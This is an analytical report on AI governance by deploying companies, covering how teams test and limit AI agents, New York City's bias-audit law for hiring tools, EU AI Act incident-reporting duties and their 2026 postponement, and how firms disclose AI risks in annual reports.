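Most of the available evidence about which outside advice companies use for AI governance is indirect, and doesn't come from the people who manage it. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of earlier literature reviews, found that those reviews cited frameworks and assessment templates from Microsoft, Google and IBM, as well as public frameworks, including NIST's and Singapore's AI Verify. Researchers therefore treat the vendors' templates as part of the field's shared resources, but this doesn't show that deployers fill them in, or that anyone changes a system as a result.

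The American public agencies in the FactSheet study used a form that their own AI governance coalition had published, so buyers don't have to get every template from a seller. But these agencies had chosen to join the coalition, and a typical company may have less help.

Even less is known about budgets. Infosys found that companies estimate they spend a quarter of their AI budgets on responsible AI, but it did not establish who argued for the money or what persuaded the board. Privacy professionals gained influence partly by stressing the danger of fines. An AI governance manager could similarly use EY's figure of $4.4 million for the average loss to win funding for a control, perhaps without believing it.

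Interviewers could trace this influence by asking governance staff where each item on their current risk list came from. They could then compare the list's wording with published templates, since people forget their sources and copied headings are easy to recognise. For each item, they could also ask who pays for work on it and when it last led the company to change or stop using an AI system. A company might have copied 20 risks from a vendor's template, funded work on six and changed a system because of one.

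## Whether deployers test and monitor their systems

Much of the evidence on how deployers test AI comes from surveys by firms that sell controls. McKinsey, for example, found that more companies recognise a risk than work to reduce it. Independent researchers have closely studied teams that run AI agents and employers in New York City, where the law requires bias audits of some hiring software. The agent teams relied heavily on human review, and most had no fixed set of test cases. Few of the employers published an audit, but outsiders couldn't tell how many were breaking the law because it gave employers so much freedom to decide whether it applied to them.

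### How teams test their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in use or on trial and on a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results are based on the 86 systems that had reached production or a pilot.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no formal test set (a collection of tasks with known right answers). They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given a new version with results from users given the old one. These methods find real faults, but often only after users have run into them. The other five teams built their own test sets, one from scratch with answers from experts and four from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

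In the survey, 74% of respondents used human review to evaluate their agents, 52% had another AI model judge the output, and 42% used fixed rules. Pan and colleagues write in their summary that 74% depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure shows only how many used human review at all. The question had 31 respondents, and even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be between about 57% and 86%.

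All the interviewed teams that used an AI judge combined it with human review. In some teams, the judge rated its confidence in each answer, and experts checked the low-confidence answers plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because the judge can give a high confidence rating and still be wrong. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 answers a day, the judge passes 900, and 2% of those are wrong. Experts who check 5% of the passed answers would see about one of the 18 mistakes each day. They would learn within weeks that the judge misses errors, but most of the wrong answers would already have been sent out. Pan and colleagues report how many teams use human review but do not report how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

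The participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about agents. Pan and colleagues describe them as the leading edge of practice, so ordinary deployers probably test less. IBM employs some of the researchers, and the study's funders include IBM, Accenture, Amazon and Google. Some of these companies sell testing tools and could benefit from a finding that testing is weak, although Pan and colleagues recommend further research, not products.

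Conference speakers gave a similar account. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) analysed 138 practitioner talks released between September 2024 and September 2025. Speakers said early deployments were unstable and showed the need for deeper evaluation and monitoring. Many teams then began with simple tasks, tested thoroughly and gave agents more freedom in stages. The talks are good evidence of what practitioners recommend to each other, but Su and colleagues did not count how many companies follow the advice. They also used AI models to extract the themes, which they then checked.

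### Limits on what agents may do

Many teams made up for limited testing by giving their agents less to do. In 16 of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, agents followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five.

Teams also restricted their agents' access. One team's agents investigate software failures and write bug reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Other agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and must pass automatic checks before their changes reach real systems.

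These limits can prevent faults that nobody thought to test for, since an agent that can't delete files won't delete the wrong one. A step limit gives weaker protection, because an agent can send a payment to the wrong account in a single step. Read-only access doesn't prevent wrong advice or leaks, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. The limits may have loosened since 2025, as models have become more capable.

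The people building agents had different priorities from the consultancies, whose reports give much space to security, privacy and governance. When asked about their main development challenge, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Interviewed teams prioritised correct output over security and relied on measures such as read-only access to keep systems safe. However, engineers would naturally rank engineering problems first, and colleagues may handle governance.

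### Testing for harm, and stopping the system

Most of this testing checks whether an agent does its job. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of respondents had built agents to raise productivity and 12% to reduce risk. Interviewed teams commonly measured success by how long a task took from start to finish, which does not show whether the agent harmed anyone.

One of the interviewed teams runs an agent that prepares clinicians' requests for insurers to approve treatment. Suppose a hospital uses a similar agent for 1,000 requests a month, and the agent sometimes leaves out scan reports stored in a separate archive. The table uses invented details to show what four kinds of check might find.

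| Check | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Test of business performance | Staff spend four minutes on a request instead of 40, and insurers approve 94% at the first attempt instead of 92% |
| Test for harm | Urgent requests for cancer patients often lack a scan report, and each refusal delays treatment by two weeks |
| Monitoring dashboard | Requests began to time out at 3 a.m. because an insurer's website was down |
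| Person able to stop the system | A nurse sees three incomplete cancer requests in one morning and returns all such requests to staff |

The first result is accurate, and the hospital's managers could reasonably be pleased with it. To get the second result, someone had to identify the patients a refusal would hurt most and examine their requests separately. The interviewed team learned about mistakes late, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

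The dashboard will show the website failure sooner than any nurse would notice it, but it will show the missing scans only if someone has set it up to check for them. The nurse can spot a problem that nobody defined in advance, though she might miss a slow rise in errors across 1,000 requests. She also needs the authority to stop the agent, because if she can only message the IT department, the agent will keep submitting incomplete requests until someone reads the message.

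Some dashboards record even less about risk, because their purpose is to show whether employees use the software. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, explains that Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts anyone who has performed at least one intentional action in the past 28 days as an active user. A hospital could report that 90% of its clinicians were active users without knowing whether any of them had checked an answer. (Young is a consultant who proposes a different way to measure adoption, and that method is untested on real companies.)

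Many of the agent teams had people approve individual actions, which gives those people some power to prevent harm. Pan and colleagues don't report how many teams could switch off the whole system, or how quickly.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City tried to make deployers test for bias. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

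The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different races and sexes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. Dividing the women's selection rate (40%) by the men's (50%) gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb.

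Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scored 0.5 could comply by publishing that figure, and could keep using the tool unless another law prohibited it. The theory was that applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, and that publicity and the threat of lawsuits would push employers to use fairer tools.

### The search for published audits

Early searches found few audit results. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, a report for a legal trade publication, Fleischer-Black located five companies' results. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

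Those 18 reports are 5% of the sample, and the share among employers in general may have been lower. In a pilot search, the researchers had already found 14 employers with published audits. They added the employers from that search to a list of 511 and randomly drew the 391 from it, so about 11 of the 18 reports could have come from employers already known to have one.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks buy the same software for scoring applications. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and interviews and experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives interviews 40% and the score and experience 30% each, so it doesn't need one, although the software may be biased in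 the same way.

Each bank decides for itself which description fits, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers in the study, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it had complied by no longer using such tools for jobs in New York City. It would count as having published nothing, though its applicants may have been better protected than those of an employer that published an audit.

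Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell why an audit is missing. The employer might have no such tool, not know about the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it won't publish.

Employers had reasons not to publish their audits. Fines for a single violation lasting all year would total at most $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would give the plaintiff useful evidence. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit.

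The published results fit that account. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8, whereas some auditors believed that many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fall below it. However, the sample was small, and Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad audits.

### The part vendors and auditors played

Vendors influenced the law before it took effect. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on the public comments on the draft rules and interviews with 17 people who worked with the law, many of them auditors. Vendors asked for narrower definitions and more control over audits. The test of whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision stayed, as industry wanted. Civil society groups had wanted it removed, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt.

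The law makes employers responsible for arranging an audit, according to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. But vendors often hold the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted sharing it and that confidentiality agreements got in the way. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit needed.

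Other vendors made compliance easy by arranging audits themselves. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and some employers in the 2023 search had posted the same report as their vendor. According to Gerchick and colleagues, later audits of tools from the interview software company HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, also seemed to share results. Pooling helps employers with few applicants, but a tool could look fair across 20 employers and still disadvantage women at one that sets a higher pass mark.

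Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure of nine in 386, since one audit can contain dozens of ratios. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one audit used randomly generated scores, which can't show how a tool treats people.

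Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example with 100 men and 100 women, another 50 people had applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If all 50 were women whom the tool advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants resemble the rest.

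Even a complete audit may cover only part of the hiring process. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether to examine the tool alone or the whole process around it. If recruiters ignore older women's high scores, an audit of the scores won't reveal it.

Three firms (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports. Some auditors that Groves and colleagues interviewed also sold advice, training or software for responsible AI, and two said these services earned them more than audits did. American law bars accountants from selling certain other services to companies whose accounts they audit, but auditors of hiring tools disagreed about whether giving advice made them less independent. One auditor said that working closely with clients on their data led to better audits, and that the law on hiring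 tools had got clients to think about responsible AI and record how their systems worked. This is one auditor's account of work they were paid to do, so it is weak evidence that hiring became fairer.

### What official auditors found

In December 2025 New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city department that enforces the law relied on complaints, but three quarters of the test calls that auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department also found only one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same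 audits.

The gap suggests that an employer with a poor audit had little to fear even if the department looked at it, though a possible problem isn't a proven violation. An applicant would also have struggled to complain, since she would rarely know whether the law covered the tool that rejected her.

The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DLA Piper gives the same advice. DCI is one of the three main auditors, and both firms would gain from employers' worry, much as personnel lawyers gained from the threat of dismissal lawsuits.

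WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, gives more reason to take the warning seriously. It reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under a new commissioner, whose early priorities include decisions made by algorithms. Only later counts of audits and penalties will show whether this leads employers to test more.

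Public agencies that use AI have had similar trouble. A state audit covering January 2019 to November 2024 found that safeguards at New York State agencies had not kept pace with their use of AI, Government Technology reported. Those agencies use it for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and detecting fraudulent driving licence applications. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported a further audit, which criticised the city government for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but a longer list, though useful, doesn't show whether anyone has tested them.

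### Why testing is weak

The time and work needed to build a test are part of the explanation. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling test data, because their fields had no public data they could use. Others built a different version for each client, so a test set made for one would not suit the next. Senior managers were also pressing for adoption, according to the talks that Su and colleagues studied, and a team under that pressure may not get months to build a test.

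Lack of skill probably matters more among employers than among agent teams. Groves and colleagues heard of clients who thought their tools couldn't be biased because they collected no data on ethnicity or gender. One client without gender data assumed that half of its applicants were women. But the interviews about agents included large technology companies with their own AI research labs, and 15 of the 20 teams still had no formal test set. For them, the task itself was often hard to test. A programmer can run an agent's code and see whether it works, but a hospital may wait weeks to learn that an approval request was incomplete.

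Deployers can test a model without examining its inner workings. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, but they could still give those models their own cases and mark the answers. Lack of access to data is a more serious obstacle to hiring audits, because an employer can't calculate selection rates from records that its vendor won't release.

Weak enforcement is a convincing explanation for the missing hiring audits, since an employer could avoid the cost and legal risk of an audit with little chance of a fine. Its effect is hard to separate from the effect of letting employers decide whether the law applied to them, because both conditions existed from the start. Weak enforcement also does not explain why teams working on agents lack test sets, since their companies already lose time and customers when an agent fails.

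Advice from vendors and consultancies could also affect how much deployers test, but none of these studies measured that effect. Pan and colleagues did not compare teams that kept a vendor's default settings with teams that changed them, or teams that hired an adviser with teams that did not. The research by Groves and colleagues doesn't cover the large management consultancies, which were not carrying out Local Law 144 audits at the time of the interviews. The closest evidence is auditors' recollections of vendors that withheld data, and one auditor's account of clients that began to document their systems.

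Legal advice may affect who sees a test's results as well as whether the test happens. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers carry out a "privileged review" of their bias audits, which would generally keep the findings confidential. An employer that found a biased tool this way could replace it without giving evidence to potential plaintiffs, and applicants the tool had already rejected would probably never learn of the bias.

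## Whether deployers report incidents and disclose risks

An employer that replaces a biased hiring tool without reporting the bias does not protect applicants to other employers that use the same tool. European law will require deployers to report some such failures, but legislators postponed the duty in 2026. A growing share of companies mention AI as a risk in their annual reports, but almost none describe harm that an AI system has caused.

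### Whom a deployer can tell

Suppose a retailer in Germany uses a vendor's software to rank job applications, and a recruiter notices that it marks down people who have taken parental leave. The retailer could stop using the ranking and reread the last 400 applications, but this would help only its own applicants.

If the retailer told the vendor about the fault and the vendor fixed it for every customer, applicants to other employers using the software could benefit too. A regulator could check that the vendor had done so and look for the same fault in competing products. The rejected applicants would probably find out only if the retailer wrote to them or made a public statement.

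Vendors ask for much less in their own documents. The notice rules from Google Cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI cover security, so the retailer could follow all three without telling anybody about a biased ranking.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has more requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, which here means the vendor.

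According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of these systems must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and must tell the regulator and the provider or distributor without undue delay.

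After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. The definition, most of which appears in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of the law, covers four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
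- serious harm to property or the environment

What the retailer discovered would probably count as a breach of fundamental rights, since penalising parental leave can be unlawful discrimination. The insurer's mistake about the burst pipe would probably create no duty, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not household claims.

The provider must then send the regulator a formal report. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider has at most 15 days, or ten if someone has died. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of the law that affects people in several countries. These periods can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a deployer that waits a week to tell the provider may use up about half of the provider's time to investigate. A deployer that can't reach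 the provider takes over the reporting.

Banks and other financial firms meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's existing rules on internal governance. This saves them from doing the same work twice, but a bank could have a sound governance process and still not notice that its model scores one group of borrowers too low.

Neither article requires the deployer to report an incident publicly or tell the people harmed. But deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, so a rejected applicant would at least know to ask about the system.

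### What advisers tell deployers to report

Law firms explain these reporting duties to clients with varying clarity. Freshfields tells deployers to inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It adds that the European Commission, in draft guidance, interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, an older checklist, also lists notifying the provider and the regulator.

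By contrast, Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* states that "the reporting obligations only apply to providers" of high-risk systems. That is a fair summary of Article 73, which the draft guidance covers, but a retailer that read only this sentence could conclude that it had nobody to notify, even though Article 26 requires deployers to notify others of serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) also describes the duty as one for providers.

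Financial firms already report major computer failures and cyber threats under another EU law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that they will have to file an additional report under the AI Act only when an incident involves fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals. A bank's existing incident team may be good at spotting system failures but have no experience of spotting discrimination.

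All of this guidance is about legal duties, so it gives a deployer little reason to consider public disclosure. A retailer that asked only what the law required would learn about its duties to the vendor and the regulator, but might never discuss whether to write to the applicants.

### The delay to December 2027

Deployers' duties under Article 26 were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators mainly attributed the delay to late technical standards and to countries' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

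The amendment does not postpone Article 73, which requires providers to report incidents. But that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the section that defines them is among those postponed, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until that section applies.

If a vendor first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, before the deadline, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Other employers can buy the unchanged tool in 2029, and it will still be exempt, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors often change AI products, so many products will lose this exemption. But it gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer.

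The amendment also lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards. Many of the New York hiring audits lacked this information for some applicants.

Technology vendors had wanted the EU to delay its AI Act. The lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposed delay and called for "bolder" action, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). A critic in the same article warned that a biased model could keep someone from getting a loan without their knowledge.

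### How advisers presented the delay

Firms that sell compliance had the opposite interest, since a client with 16 more months may postpone a purchase, but the large consultancies were fairly restrained. Capgemini's infographic *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (March 2026) set out the proposed dates and warned that earlier official guidance could bring the duties forward. The final law has fixed dates without that trigger, so a client still using the infographic would have an outdated plan. Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* explained that the extra time was meant for finishing the technical standards, and that nobody knew what would happen if they were still not ready.

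Smaller specialists were more insistent. DPO Consulting's *The AI Act Delay* told businesses "you cannot relax". Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* warned that clients who relaxed were heading for "an expensive surprise". Holistic AI sells AI governance software and produced many of the New York bias audits, so it may lose sales if clients relax.

Taken literally, the headline is misleading, because the client's legal deadline did move, as Holistic AI later explains. The advice to keep working is still reasonable because the retailer's software can reject parents in 2026 as easily as in 2028, other laws already forbid discrimination, and a monitoring system may take months to build. Two law firms with less to gain from selling software gave similar advice in calmer terms. Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* told businesses not to defer their planning, and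 White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* told them to update their compliance roadmaps.

*The EU AI Act Omnibus*, from the advisory firm Verdantix, lists five tasks for risk leaders, including recording when each generative system entered the market and checking vendors' launch dates. These tasks would help a company work out which rules apply to it, but that is different from preparing to report a failure. None of the five is to give recruiters a way to report a ranking that looks wrong, which the retailer could set up in a week.

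There is little evidence of what deployers did with the extra time. DPO Consulting mentions businesses that had "quietly shelved" their compliance work, but this is a passing remark by a firm that wants them to resume it.

### How many companies mention AI risk

Few deployers yet have a duty to report AI incidents, so researchers have studied the documents companies write for investors and the public. Three studies searched large numbers of these documents, and the Conference Board, a business research group, counted disclosures by the largest American companies.

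| Study | What counted | Wider sample | Largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaworski and Sutton | A risk attributed to AI in a British annual report published in 2025 | 41% of reports | 69% of reports from FTSE 100 companies |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | A mention of AI in the risk section of a US filing for 2024 | 43% of companies | Not given |
| Saeri and colleagues | Any of the 24 risks in the MIT list, in public documents up to early 2026 | 38% of the world's 1,000 largest companies (estimate) | 68% of the 100 largest |
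| The Conference Board | AI described as a material risk in a US filing by August 2025 | Not given | 72% of the S&P 500 |

The figures are close even though their definitions differ widely, and some of the agreement is probably luck. They consistently show that most of the largest companies now mention AI risk somewhere. The last row comes from The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, which puts the 2023 share at only 12%.

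Jaworski and Sutton (2026) collected 9,821 annual reports published by 1,362 listed companies between 2020 and early 2026 for the British study, *The AI Risk Observatory*. A keyword search found 24,189 passages about AI. A language model then labelled each passage as describing the company's use of AI, a risk, a supplier, an actual harm, or none of these in particular. It also rated how detailed the risk passages were.

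The share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what Jaworski and Sutton call substantive risk disclosure. To qualify, a passage had to explain how a problem could arise and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. One of their examples is a company that set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date. Most reports that mentioned risk named an area such as regulation without explaining what could go wrong or what the company was doing about it.

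The 4.3% figure may be too low. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its risk passages received, so a report with two detailed passages and five vague ones counted as vague. The 41.2% figure may be slightly too high, because a human checker agreed with only 82% of the model's risk labels. The checker's sample came from large companies, so the model's accuracy on small companies' reports is unknown.

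Small companies disclosed much less. Only 6.4% of reports from companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, mentioned AI risk, although 30% disclosed that the company used AI. AIM companies follow lighter governance rules and have fewer staff to write reports. A small lender could therefore rely heavily on one model without telling its investors about the risk.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues looked beyond annual reports. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, then searched their websites for ethics principles, governance policies and similar documents. They collected 539. A language model picked out possible acknowledgements of each of the 24 risks, and people checked the results. Saeri and colleagues also emailed 173 of the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 responded.

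The study found that 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks, and it estimates that 62% of the top 1,000 did the same, plus or minus eight percentage points. Each of the 100 companies sampled at random from the other 900 represents nine, so the estimate implies that about 65 of the sampled companies acknowledged none.

Some companies may manage AI well without writing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one precaution and 68 acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks, so at least three reported precautions without acknowledging any of those risks. Saeri and colleagues found that companies rarely linked a precaution to a particular risk. An investor who reads that a bank has an AI ethics committee, for example, can't tell whether the committee has reviewed the bank's loan model.

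The American study has the broadest coverage and the simplest measure. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of filings with such a word in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. These figures slightly overstate how many filings described a risk, because about a tenth of the sentences the researchers later read closely did not describe one.

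Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' close reading covered 50 companies, including the ten largest technology firms. Much of the language was generic. Meta, for example, warned that there could be "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services". The technology firms tended to blame societal harm on other people's misuse of AI and said less about faults in their own systems. The researchers did not measure how common generic wording was, so their study supports saying that companies often use it but does not support a percentage.

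Mentions of AI risk also don't always concern the company's own AI. Many filings warn that criminals may use AI to attack the company, or that competitors may use it better. Of all the American companies, 26% mentioned AI in the risk section but not in the section describing their business. A property company's warning about faked emails describes a real problem, but it doesn't show whether deployers test and monitor their systems.

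### Why so few harms appear

Jaworski and Sutton's model flagged passages about actual harm in only seven of the 9,821 reports. They read these passages and found that only four of the reports described a real incident caused by AI.

The number of harms the model missed is unknown, because none of the passages used to check it described a real harm. The check also produced 40 false alarms in 474 passages, which is hard to reconcile with only nine passages labelled as harm in the whole collection. The model may have worked differently in the two runs. The true number of reports describing harm could therefore be higher than four, though it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

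Serious harms may be rare, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Many companies still use AI mainly to draft text or summarise documents, and staff may correct most of the mistakes. However, about 410 of the British companies with 2025 reports said they used AI. If 8% of them had an incident that year, the rate in McKinsey's survey, about 33 companies would have had something to describe. The survey's respondents may have used AI more heavily than these companies, but four reports in more than six years is still far fewer than that rate would suggest.

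Companies also can't disclose problems they haven't noticed. The retailer would have had nothing to report if its recruiter had trusted the ranking. Most of the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal test set. A lack of reported harm is therefore more reassuring when a company regularly rechecks a sample of its decisions.

A high threshold for disclosure would keep even well-documented harms out of annual reports, which are written for investors and cover what could matter to the business as a whole. Suppose a lender with £2 billion of revenue overcharges 300 customers by £1,000 each because of a faulty model. The £300,000 it repays may matter a lot to those customers, but it is 0.015% of the lender's revenue, too little to interest most shareholders.

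Some companies will know about a harm and choose to stay silent because a specific account could help someone sue, alarm investors or put off customers. Saeri and colleagues point out that companies gain little credit for disclosing AI risks and may attract criticism. The behaviour of the New York employers that paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them is consistent with this.

These explanations call for different remedies. Better testing would reveal harms that nobody has noticed, but would not make a company publish them. A lower legal threshold would require companies to report smaller harms, and legal protection for those that report promptly might make them less likely to stay silent deliberately. The annual reports alone can't show which explanation matters most. A researcher could learn more by comparing companies' internal complaint records with what they published.

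Regulators' records would be another source, but nobody seems to have published 2026 figures for AI incidents reported by deployers, and there is little to count yet. As of August 2026, according to Saeri and colleagues, the few confidential channels designed for AI incidents were in the EU and California, for developers of the most powerful models. EU financial firms must report major computer incidents, which will include some AI failures. A 2022 American law will require many companies in critical sectors to report cyber incidents, but it has not yet taken effect. Neither requirement would cover, for example, a hiring tool that penalises parents.

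Reported incidents will probably rise when the EU reporting duties begin, as they do when a company improves its monitoring. Some people may present the rise as proof of a growing threat.

Reporting rules can change what companies do, though the evidence comes from fields other than AI. Saeri and colleagues cite research that found British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after they had to report them. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, American companies wrote more about cybersecurity risk after regulators issued guidance, but researchers disagree about whether the quality of disclosure improved. The British rule required a number that readers could compare from year to year. Requiring companies to report how many decisions they had to reverse because of AI errors would be closer to the British rule than requiring them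 to discuss AI risk.

### Whether companies repeat their advisers

Vendors and consultancies mostly stress inaccuracy, security, privacy and compliance. If their advice shapes how companies think about AI risk, the companies' disclosures should emphasise similar risks.

| Disclosures | Most common AI risks |
|---|---|
| 100 largest companies (Saeri and colleagues) | Discrimination (41%), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%) |
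| British reports, 2025 (Jaworski and Sutton) | Competition (27%), cybersecurity (26%), operational or technical failure (24%) |
| 50 US companies, 2024 (Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues) | Legal and competitive risks |
| S&P 500, to August 2025 (The Conference Board) | Reputation (38%), cybersecurity (20%) |

Security is prominent in three of the four rows, and companies and advisers are both concerned about legal trouble. They also neglect some of the same subjects. Only 3% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged inequality and unemployment as a risk of AI, and none of the 50 American companies mentioned job losses caused by AI.

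But the companies' disclosures differ clearly from the advice and from McKinsey's survey findings. Inaccuracy is near the top of the risks listed in the advice, yet only 16% of the largest companies acknowledged the risk of false information and 18% the risk that AI performs unreliably. Those companies acknowledged discrimination most often, while McKinsey's survey found relatively few organisations working to reduce unfairness. A company can easily publish a principle against discrimination without testing for it. About 12% of the British reports mentioned risks from suppliers, such as dependence on an AI vendor. McKinsey's text on AI trust leaves out these supplier risks.

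The contrast comes partly from how researchers sorted the risks. The MIT list has no category for a company's fear of falling behind its competitors, so Saeri and colleagues could not have found it however often companies mentioned it. In the British reports, it was the most common risk. Consultancies also often promise clients a competitive edge from AI, which implies that companies without AI will fall behind.

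Companies could disclose exactly the same risks that their advisers describe without having learned about them from those advisers. The share of British reports mentioning AI risk rose from 9.8% to 30.4% in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT. Directors, consultants and journalists were all reacting to the same product. Companies in the same industry also face the same laws, and their lawyers can read each other's filings. Clients can also influence their advisers.

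Distinctive wording would be better evidence of a consultancy's influence. Jaworski and Sutton have published the passages they collected, so a researcher could search them for unusual phrases from a consultancy's report and check whether companies used those phrases before the report came out. If the phrases then spread faster among the consultancy's clients than among similar companies that hired someone else, the consultancy's advice would be a likely source. But consultancies rarely publish full client lists, so the researcher would probably need the consultancy's help.
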